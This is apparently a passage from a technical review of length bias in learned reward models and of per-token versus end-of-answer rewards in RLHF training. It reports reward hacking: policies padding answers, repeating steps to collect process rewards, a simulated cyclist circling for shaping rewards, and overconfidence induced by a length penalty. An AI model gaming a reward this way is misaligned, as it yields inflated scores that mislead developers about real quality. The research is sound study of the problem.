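The linear term, the most direct use of a token count, failed in two settings out of three, meaning that the reward did not rise during training. Balancing the data on Stack had the best result. The answers became shorter than the starting model's and still beat those from standard PPO. The same change did much less on RLCD, where the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

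On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right for 55.7 per cent of the pairs, so the original model had learned little beyond length.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair to find out why the bias could persist after balancing. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. The models may therefore have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs and learned little from most of the data.

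### What later work found

These early results come from small models, and the reward models had low accuracy, but length bias also appears in later work. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores on RM-Bench, even though the model's training data contained no explicit preference for length. The best correction tested in the paper lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

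Policies still exploit the bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards relative to the group kept them at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Longer answers can't explain that gain, so the pattern Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT is not inevitable.

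### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction adds the linear penalty, −a × n, to the learned score. Developers can set the price a by trial and error, or estimate it from a set of scored answers. The slope that removes the linear correlation is

a = correlation × (standard deviation of scores ÷ standard deviation of lengths)

If the correlation between reward and length is 0.5 and their standard deviations are 2 points and 200 tokens, the penalty a is 0.005 points per token, so an answer that is 100 tokens longer loses half a point.

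ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 scores, replaces the token count with its own verbosity score:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Its developers chose a separate λ for each of the other scores so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference set of answers. A learned verbosity score could in principle distinguish a dense long answer from a padded one, but it can also make errors that a token count can't.

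ODIN, a method from 2024, separates the two during training. The reward model has one output layer for quality and another for length, and the sum of their scores has to predict the comparisons. In outline, the loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss for the sum + a × (|ρ(quality score, n)| − ρ(length score, n))

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The second term pushes everything that varies with length into the length score. After training, the developers discard the length layer and use only the quality score as the reward. *Loose lips sink ships* follows a similar idea, known as a product of experts, in which a second model absorbs the length bias while the main model learns the rest.

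### Curves and causal penalties

These methods assume that reward rises with length along a straight line. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with length among short answers, flattened for longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. Suppose the bias adds one point between 100 and 300 tokens and nothing between 300 and 900. A straight-line correction fitted to the end points subtracts 1/800 of a point per token. It removes only 0.25 of the point added between 100 and 300 tokens, then subtracts another 0.75 between 300 and 900, where the extra length had added nothing.

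To fit the curve, they first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict the reward model's score. The network's prediction r̂ then enters the loss of the reward model:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(score, r̂)|

Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, because the bias changes as the reward model improves. In tests, accuracy fell on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and rose on pairs where it was shorter. The first kind made up 58 per cent of the test set, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that it fell because the reward model no longer used length as a shortcut. This is plausible, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 58 per cent.

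Causal regularization, as in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a different question: would the score change if the length changed and everything else stayed the same? No dataset contains both versions of every answer, so the method uses a substitute. It sorts answers into groups by length and penalizes differences between the groups in the distribution of the reward model's internal summaries h:

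loss = preference loss + λ × differences in h between length groups

This covers relationships of any shape. But if longer answers in the data really are more complete, the penalty also pushes the model away from representing that completeness.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect its internal summaries for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtract the average summary of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the summary of every new answer:

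corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Since the score is w · h, the correction changes it to

corrected score = w · h − (p · h) × (w · p)

The first factor in the last term measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose, and the second measures how much its output layer rewards verbosity. The procedure lowers the scores of verbose answers if w · p is positive and raises them if it is negative, so it can correct a bias either for or against verbosity.

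Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones. The first two numeric columns show the correlation with length across all answers in RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. The last two show the average correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. They built a new direction for the AlpacaEval test.

| Reward model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Same prompt, before | Same prompt, after |
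|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | −0.061 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | 0.134 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.041 |

Across all answers, the correlation fell sharply for DeBERTa and rose for the other four, but only the rise for AllenAI-Llama-8B was statistically significant. Among answers to the same prompt, all five correlations moved towards zero.

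The correlation within prompts matters more for training with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can change the correlation across all answers without changing what the policy learns. A method by Huang and colleagues (2025) calibrates scores against length across all prompts. On the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

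The practical benefit for recent models looks small. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while the other models changed by at most 0.2 points.

### When zero correlation is the wrong target

Suppose a user asks for five ways to lower a heating bill, and each sound suggestion takes 40 tokens and deserves one point. Answers with one to five suggestions have 40 to 200 tokens and should score 1 to 5, so quality and length are perfectly correlated. Removing that correlation means subtracting one point per 40 tokens, which leaves every answer with a score of 0. GRPO would then learn nothing from this group of answers. For a question with a one-word answer, extra sentences should instead lower the score.

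Requiring zero correlation therefore penalizes useful detail on the first question and is too lenient on the second. Zhao and colleagues list this doubt about the target among their method's limitations. ALBM, another method from 2025, adjusts the correction to the prompt. A better target is for length to make no difference to the reward when answers are otherwise equal.

Fein and colleagues tested a version of this target on grade-school mathematics, where correctness is easy to hold fixed. For each problem they took a wrong answer, a concise correct answer, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the wrong answers 184, and the verbose rewrites 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

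| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) | Verbose, after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward long answers. It could not tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four recent models erred in the other direction, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. A reward model may reasonably score a padded correct solution below a concise one, but it shouldn't score it below a wrong answer.

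The same four models still had positive correlations with length across RewardBench 2. A developer who saw only those correlations might add a length penalty to a model that, at least in mathematics, already penalizes long answers too heavily.

### What a length penalty can do to confidence

A length penalty can also affect other aspects of an answer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a learned reward minus a linear length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the starting model's level, so the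 penalty caused both changes.

Dropping hedges is one way to shorten a response, but the experiment doesn't establish that this explains the change. In a multi-aspect reward, a length penalty could work against an honesty component even though neither is defined in terms of the other.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss a failed correction. A correction fitted to remove the correlation between reward and length on those answers will pass the test by construction, but the policy then learns to write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers alone can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to tell. They recommend generating new answers by optimizing the corrected reward from at least two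 starting policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

### Rufus-Air: a learned reward with a length penalty

The Rufus-Air recipe, which Chang and colleagues released in September 2026, combines a learned reward with a computed metric to train a model with 106 billion parameters. Its last stage uses GRPO with Skywork-Qwen-8B, one of the reward models in the tables above, as the learned reward. Answers had grown longer in earlier stages without a matching gain in usefulness, so Chang and colleagues added a linear length penalty. It lowers the score of an over-length answer if the raw score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged.

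Applying the penalty only to positive scores is questionable for a Bradley-Terry model, because its zero point is arbitrary. The training prompts came from Anthropic's data, where the reward model gave even the preferred answers an average score of −4.23. A long answer with that score would escape the penalty. The policy's own answers probably scored higher, but the prompt still partly determined whether the penalty applied.

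The stage raised the win rate on the second version of ArenaHard from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent for creative writing. Chang and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the learned reward and how much from the token count. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The benchmarks they name test competition mathematics and whether the model follows checkable instructions, so they might not reveal the overconfidence and loss of factual accuracy that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

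## What changes when reward is paid per token instead of once at the end?

Rewards given within an answer indicate which parts raised or lowered the score, which a single reward at the end does not. If these rewards add up to the score the whole answer would have received anyway, the policy's objective stays the same and the information arrives earlier. But if each sentence or token adds its own reward, the total also depends on how many there are, and the policy may be able to increase it by writing more.

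### Where each reward lands

A fuller version of the reward formula from Wu and colleagues shows where each payment lands. Each reward model pays at the last token of its own segments, which are clauses for relevance, sentences for factuality and the whole answer for completeness:

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β log [π(t) ÷ π₀(t)]

Here Rₖ(j) is model k's score for its segment j, wₖ is the model's weight, and Tₖⱼ is the position of the segment's last token. The term 1[t = Tₖⱼ] equals 1 if token t ends the segment and 0 otherwise. The last term is the drift penalty, as before.

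The weights in the question-answering experiments were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a sentence has two relevant clauses separated by a comma and contains a false claim. The policy receives +0.3 at the comma and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at the full stop. If the answer ends there, the weighted completeness score is added at the same token.

The learning algorithm credits each token with the reward that follows it, so the −0.5 given at the full stop counts against every word of the false sentence, and to some extent against the sentences before it.

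### Four sentences, one of them false

Suppose a policy writes four sentences and the third is false. A factuality model gives them +1, +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 2. The table shows the reward remaining at the start of each sentence.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Still to come, paid per sentence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
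| Still to come, paid at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the reward is given once at the end, the reward to come is 2 at every point, so it doesn't distinguish the false sentence from the others. Rewarding each sentence separately makes the reward to come lowest where the false sentence begins. The signal is still imprecise, because the second sentence has less reward to come than the first even though it is equally true.

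PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from these figures. Suppose three in four sentences are usually true, so the average reward per sentence is 0.5, and the value model's prediction depends only on how many sentences remain. It predicts 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which gives advantages of 0, −0.5, −1 and +0.5. With a single reward at the end, a value model that doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones predicts 2 throughout. The answer's reward is exactly 2, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the false sentence.

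A setting called λ can reduce the blur. PPO usually calculates the advantage from the surprise δ at each token, which is the reward received plus the change in the prediction:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t + 1) − V(t)

advantage at t = δ(t) + λδ(t + 1) + λ²δ(t + 2) + …

V(t) is the prediction just before token t, and the formulas leave out discounting of later rewards. With λ = 1, the sum equals the reward to come minus the prediction. A smaller λ makes distant surprises count less. Wu and colleagues searched over several values and chose 0.95 for rewards within the answer and 0.99 for a single reward at the end. A surprise 20 tokens later counts for 36 per cent of its size at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99. If each of the four sentences has 20 tokens, λ = 0.95 gives advantages of +0.51, +0.03, −1.32 and +0.50 at their last tokens, which is much closer to judging each sentence separately.

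An accurate value model could produce the same advantages without any early rewards. If it recognized false claims, its prediction of the final sum would rise from 2 to 2.5 and then 3 as the true sentences appeared, and fall to 1.5 after the false one. With λ = 1, the advantages would again be 0, −0.5, −1 and +0.5. But it would have to learn to detect falsehoods from final sums alone, whereas a factuality model has already trained on marked errors. Memory limits also led Wu and colleagues to use a value model smaller than the policy.

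### Spreading a fixed total over the answer

The toxicity reward described earlier credits each sentence with the change it makes to the classifier's score for the text so far. Suppose the score is 0 for an empty text and 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 after each of four sentences.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
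| Reward for the sentence | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The rewards add up to −0.6. A single reward at the end would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two totals always differ by 1, so they rank all answers in the same order. Only the third sentence receives a large penalty.

These rewards measure a change in the reading, which may not match the quality of the sentence itself. If the fourth sentence is as offensive as the third, it still gets 0 because the reading did not rise. A bland fifth sentence that diluted the text and lowered the reading to 0.5 would get +0.1. The end-of-answer reward would rise by the same 0.1, so this flaw comes from the original score, and redistributing the reward does not make it worse.

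The method needs scores for unfinished texts, which many reward models have never seen. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, argues that scoring partial answers therefore produces inaccurate rewards, and proposes using Shapley values to divide the finished answer's score among its parts. A Shapley value is a part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added, and the values sum to the difference between the full score and the score with no parts. However, the calculation compares texts with and without each part, so it also needs scores for incomplete texts.

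*RED* (2024) obtains token-level rewards from a holistic reward model by applying the model's output layer at each token of the answer. The reward becomes denser but doesn't measure any new aspect. For example, if the reward model scores confident answers higher, the token rewards will be higher where the answer sounds confident.

### Potential-based shaping

A theorem from 1999 explains why redistribution can leave the goal unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered extra rewards that guide a learner towards a distant goal. They gave every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and made the extra reward for moving from s to s′

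F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. For text, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and γ is often 1. The extra rewards over a whole answer then add up to

Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every finished answer is 0, only −Φ(prompt) remains, and no choice of words can change that.

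*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, uses a bicycle example to show the danger of extra rewards that are not based on potentials. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal pays 100, and the designers add 3 for every move towards it. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back costs 1, so the rider can keep gaining 1 by going forward and back for ever. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. If the extra reward instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a move back also loses 3, and the round trip costs 2, as it did without the extra reward.

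Three conditions of the guarantee matter here: the potential can depend only on the state, F has to use the same discount as training, and the potential has to be 0 at the end of the episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the last condition also applies when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. For a language model, this happens when an answer reaches the length limit.

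The toxicity reward fits the theorem after a small adjustment. The original reward is a single 0.4 at the end, the potential of an unfinished text is minus its toxicity, and the potential of a finished answer is 0. The four rewards are then −0.1, 0, −0.5 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. These are the sentence rewards in the table with a constant of 1 added to the last one.

If developers kept the final reward and added the changes in potential, but forgot to return the potential to 0 at the end, the total would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is 1 minus twice the toxicity. If toxicity were the only component, the reward would still rank answers in the same order. In a multi-aspect reward, however, toxicity would have double its intended weight relative to the other components.

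*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the theorem directly to conversations. It sets the potential to 0 at the start and end of a conversation and gives the reward for each turn at that turn's last token. In a three-turn conversation whose final outcome is worth 1, if the potential is 0.4 after the first turn and 0.7 after the second, the turns receive 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The last turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given, so the total is 1 even if the potential was chosen badly.

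Potential-based shaping leaves the advantages unchanged if the value predictions are exact. Klassen shows that it lowers the expected reward of every action in a state, and of the state itself, by Φ(s), so the difference between them stays the same. The benefit of shaping therefore has to come from making the predictions easier to learn or the estimates less noisy.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee faster training. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, based on the true value of every square. The learner soon found good routes when its starting estimates were 0, but it had not settled after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

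### When the total grows with the answer

In the four-sentence example, suppose the policy adds a fifth sentence that is true but useless. Each error-free sentence scores +1, so the total rises from 2 to 3. The policy would have the same incentive to add the sentence if it received the whole sum at the end, because the incentive comes from adding up the scores.

A constant in the segment scores is enough to create it. If every segment's score includes a constant c, then

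total = sum of the remaining scores + c × number of segments

Adding a constant c to the reward for each segment adds c times the number of segments to the total. This puts a computed metric, the segment count, inside what may look like a purely learned reward. A positive c encourages longer answers and a negative c shorter ones. A Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary zero point, so if developers gave one after every sentence, the choice of zero would reward or penalize length.

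The scores in Wu and colleagues' scheme have a natural zero point, but adding a sentence still raises the expected reward whenever the sentence is more likely to pass than fail. A useless true sentence gets +0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for every clause that the relevance model marks as irrelevant. A sentence with one such clause therefore still adds 0.2 to the total reward, while a sentence with two subtracts 0.1. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, although the completeness model also gave the policy an incentive to include more.

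Lai and colleagues reused the factuality model, scoring each sentence +0.5 if it passed and −0.5 if it failed. When this was the only reward, the policy's answers averaged 117 tokens, against 88 for a policy trained only on the holistic reward. About 75 per cent of the sentences passed, so the average reward per sentence was 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. A positive average would be expected to lengthen answers, but the two runs also differed in what they rewarded, and factual answers may need more words.

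A per-segment reward that is never positive encourages shorter answers. If a grammar check gives −1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an extra word can lower the total but never raise it, so an empty answer would get the best possible score.

### A length bonus in ALARM's grammar reward

In their translation experiments, Lai and colleagues started with exactly this grammar check but needed positive rewards, because their method is meant to give a higher total to translations that pass the holistic threshold. They therefore applied the sigmoid function σ to the reward of every token, including those with a reward of 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(−1) = 0.27, a translation of n tokens with e errors receives

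grammar reward = 0.5 × n − 0.23 × e

once it has passed the threshold. Correcting an error earns 0.23, while adding an error-free token earns 0.5. Even an extra token with an error earns 0.27. The holistic score, measured in standard deviations, had a weight of 3, so six extra error-free tokens add as much to the total as a full standard deviation of holistic quality.

This length incentive is inferred from the published settings. Lai and colleagues do not discuss it, and their results show little sign of it. Translations averaged 37.0 tokens with ALARM and 36.5 with a plain weighted sum, which left out the sigmoid. The source sentence largely determines the length of a translation, and padding would probably lower the holistic score. If the score fell below the threshold, the translation would lose its whole grammar reward, about 18 points for 36 correct tokens.

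The same function turned factuality rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 into 0.62 and 0.38, so above the threshold, a false sentence earned more than no sentence. But ALARM's answers averaged 97.6 tokens, slightly fewer than the 98.5 for the weighted sum, so here too the drift penalty and the holistic score may have outweighed the incentive to add sentences.

### Making repetition unprofitable

The incentive has caused clearer problems in mathematical reasoning, where developers often use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Unlike the bicycle, a text never returns to an earlier state, because every token makes it longer, but a policy can still repeat a step that earned a reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies collected very high rewards by repeating unnecessary steps.

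That paper's Delta mechanism rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. If every step scores 0.8 and the scores are simply added, four steps earn 3.2 and ten earn 8. Under Delta, the intermediate scores cancel, so the reward still to come at any step is that step's weighted score plus the reward for a correct final answer, however many steps follow. The total still includes the first step's score, which changes the goal a little, but padding can't inflate the total.

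Other remedies target the repetition itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), an answer loses 0.3 if the judge finds that its reasoning repeats itself, and if the result is exactly correct, a base reward of 1 replaces the step scores. The penalty works only if the judge can distinguish repetition from a useful check.

In *Cliff* (2026), each token before the first mistake in a wrong answer receives λ × A − b, where A is the credit for a token in a correct answer, λ here is the share of that credit given to a correct beginning, and b is a baseline. If A is 1, b is 0.05 and λ is 0.2, each such token gets +0.15, so a wrong answer earns more reward the later its first mistake comes. This gain disappears if λ is at most b ÷ A, or 0.05 in this example, and the main experiments use λ = 0. The paper adds that a longer correct beginning is a problem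 only when the extra text is padding, because the reward is meant to encourage further valid reasoning.

The baseline can also favour too few steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a version that subtracts an average reward for every step. If the step rewards of two answers both add up to 1 and the baseline is 0.2, an answer with two steps keeps 0.6 and one with five steps keeps nothing. The policy in that experiment eventually wrote everything as a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

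Giving a bonus only once, when an answer reaches a milestone, keeps it from accumulating. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action is best, because it doesn't have the form the theorem requires.

### Which faults have a place in the text

Rewarding each token helps only if a fault can be traced to a part of the answer. LanguageTool can supply a token-level reward because many grammar errors can be traced to a word. But in "the results of the study shows", either "results" or "shows" could be the mistake, and a checker has to choose one.

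Annotators' low agreement on exact error boundaries suggests that factual errors and irrelevance are harder to locate. Wu and colleagues left marked spans of irrelevance under five words out of the training data because most of them carried little information or came from very strict annotators. A token-level factuality reward trained on such labels would seem more precise than the annotators' judgements were.

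Missing information has no location in the answer, so annotators could mark it only in the source passages. Of the passage sentences they marked as missing, 31 per cent contained an answer to the question, 42 per cent major background and 27 per cent minor background. A program could still reward each sentence in the answer for how much it changes a completeness score. That would credit sentences that supplied information, but it could not penalize the position where an absent sentence should have been.

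A model that scores an answer step by step has a related weakness. *Stop Summation* reports high scores for empty steps, because the process reward model received only the text up to that point and could not account for the fact that nothing more would follow.

Only some failures of honesty can be traced to a particular sentence. False claims can, and so can guesses introduced with "certainly". A contradiction involves two sentences, and the later one may be an honest correction. An answer that misleads by leaving out a risk may contain only true sentences. Calibration has to be measured across many answers, so it can't be assigned to any part of a single one. A sentence-level honesty reward would therefore cover false or overconfident statements and leave misleading omissions to a score for the whole answer.

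### Token counts and GRPO

A length penalty can be divided evenly among tokens. At 0.001 per token, a 400-token answer loses 0.4 in total, whether the policy receives the penalty token by token or all at once. A hard limit of 400 tokens would instead place the whole penalty on token 401, even if the padding came in the first sentence.

Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer. If the four-sentence answer scores 2 and the rest of its group averages less, training makes its false sentence more likely along with the true ones.

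Developers who add up sentence scores before passing them to GRPO therefore lose the information about which sentence earned which score, and the policy still has an incentive to write more sentences. Averaging the scores weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. If three of four sentences are true, the factuality rate is 0.75, and adding a useless but true fifth raises it to 0.8. Stopping after the first two sentences, if both are true, would raise it to 1.

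Some methods give tokens different shares of GRPO's advantage. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes the reward across segments of a model's reasoning and requires the segment rewards to add up to the original total. According to the paper, several variants of GRPO reweight tokens without meeting such conditions, and so change which policy is best.

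## Do denser rewards train better models?

Models have often trained faster with denser rewards, and sometimes reached a better final result, when the rewards went to the parts of an answer that earned them. But few experiments change density alone. Many also change the reward models, the labels or the training algorithm, and several measure success with the same scorer that supplied the reward.

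### The same toxicity scorer, paid more often

Wu and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 with an experiment on toxicity. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model even then, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and compared a single reward at the end of the answer with rewards for each sentence. Both kinds of reward came from the same classifier and had equivalent totals, so the comparison comes close to changing only density.

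For each test prompt, the researchers sampled four continuations and recorded the highest toxicity. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, gives the text a high probability. The figures for the two trained policies are averages over three runs.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

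Rewarding the model after each sentence removed 1.8 times as much toxicity and barely changed perplexity. Toxicity also fell sooner during training. Perspective scores were used both as the reward and to measure the result, so the policy may partly have learned to write offensive text that Perspective fails to detect. The continuations were also limited to 48 tokens, enough for two or three sentences, so the result may not hold for long answers.

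### Three reward models against one

The question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues is better known but harder to interpret. Annotators compared two policies' answers to 200 questions. The fine-grained policy was trained on the relevance, factuality and completeness models, and the other on the holistic reward. Annotators preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases and the holistic policy's in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the remaining 45 per cent.

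That is 61 questions against 49. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The evidence on completeness is stronger. Annotators found the fine-grained answer more complete on 39 questions and less complete on 19. They also marked fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the fine-grained policy's answers. Training on the holistic reward also reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, but it increased irrelevance and repetition.

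The two policies differed in more than reward density. The policy with denser rewards learned from three reward models trained on marked errors, while the other learned from a single holistic reward model trained on overall comparisons. The holistic model was also a weak baseline, since its accuracy on test pairs was only slightly better than chance. To isolate density, researchers could train another policy on the sum of the same three scores, given only at the end of each output.

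### How much information a single reward loses

In principle, a single reward at the end can be enough, because spreading the same total reward over more steps doesn't change which policy is best. Denser rewards can still change how quickly training finds that policy.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference in speed could be. Suppose an answer has n sentences, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the scorer adds an independent error with a variance of 1 to each sentence's score. If the policy receives each score separately, the only noise in its estimate of a sentence's worth is that sentence's error, with a variance of 1. If it receives only the sum, the other sentences add a variance of n − 1 and the errors add n:

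noise in the sum = (n − 1) + n = 2n − 1

For ten sentences, the variance is 19. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the policy would need about 19 times as many answers to learn the same thing about one sentence. This handicap is large, but it grows only in proportion to the answer's length, and a good value model reduces it by predicting what the other sentences contribute.

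The calculation assumes that scores for single sentences are as reliable as their share of the sum. If the errors in the separate scores had a variance of 19, rewarding each sentence separately would have no advantage over using the original sum. The assumption matters most for methods that derive local rewards from a model trained only on whole answers.

### RED: dividing a holistic score among tokens

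*RED* gives each token the change in the holistic reward model's score when that token is added:

reward for token t = score of the text up to t − score of the text up to t − 1

Suppose the score is 0.1 for the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token, 0.5 after the second and 0.8 after the third and last. The tokens' rewards are then 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, the final score minus the prompt's score. One pass through the reward model gives all the intermediate scores, so the method adds little computation.

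The main RED experiments added the method to PPO and kept the reward model unchanged, so only density differed, apart from the constant for each prompt. They measured the reward and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Task and model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
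|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward rose in all six settings, but the GPT-4 margin rose clearly in only three and barely changed in the others. On questions with LLaMA3-8B, dense rewards raised the policy's reward by 1.66 points but its GPT-4 margin by only half a point.

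The team also tested how precise the token rewards have to be. They added random noise to each token's reward, about as large as the normal variation within an answer, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO. But an earlier method, ABC, which divides the same score according to the reward model's attention weights, did worse than ordinary PPO. On questions with LLaMA-7B, its reward was −0.428, against 1.455 for PPO. One explanation is that random errors average out over many answers, while a method that consistently credits the wrong tokens keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

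RED has also been tried with two components. One reward model scored helpfulness, another scored harmfulness, and the combined reward was half the difference:

combined reward = ½ × (helpfulness − harmfulness)

With PPO and LLaMA-7B, redistributing both scores raised average helpfulness from 1.675 to 1.714 and lowered harmfulness from 0.674 to 0.406. With RLOO, which replaces the value model with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, helpfulness rose from 1.326 to 2.270, but harmfulness also rose, from 0.852 to 2.049, and the share of safe answers fell from 44.2 to 37.0 per cent. By the formula, the combined reward fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Preserving each component's total therefore does not guarantee that training will keep the same balance between them.

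### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

If local scores are noisy, it may be better to divide a reward less finely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue in *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026) that people judge claims, refusals and instructions, which are usually sentences, and that a single token often has no clear value. Their method divides a holistic reward among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each one.

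To measure a sentence's influence, the method deletes one word at a time to create up to three variants, then rescores the whole answer with each one. A regression relates the changes in the score to the changes in the sentence's internal representation. This gives each sentence an influence vector, which is longer when the score responds more strongly to changes in that sentence.

The method turns these vectors into shares with a formula from bargaining theory. M is a table of the dot products between the vectors, and b is a list of positive numbers that the algorithm adjusts until, for every sentence i,

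(M × b)ᵢ = 1 ÷ bᵢ

Sentence i's share is (M × b)ᵢ divided by the sum of these values over all sentences. For example, if two sentences have influence vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, then the entries of b are ⅓ and 1, the entries of M × b are 3 and 1, and the shares are 75 and 25 per cent.

Within each sentence, a small network trained alongside the policy decides each token's share. Multiplying the two shares gives the token's weight w, which adjusts the advantage A of the whole answer:

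advantage of a token = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w ÷ average w)]

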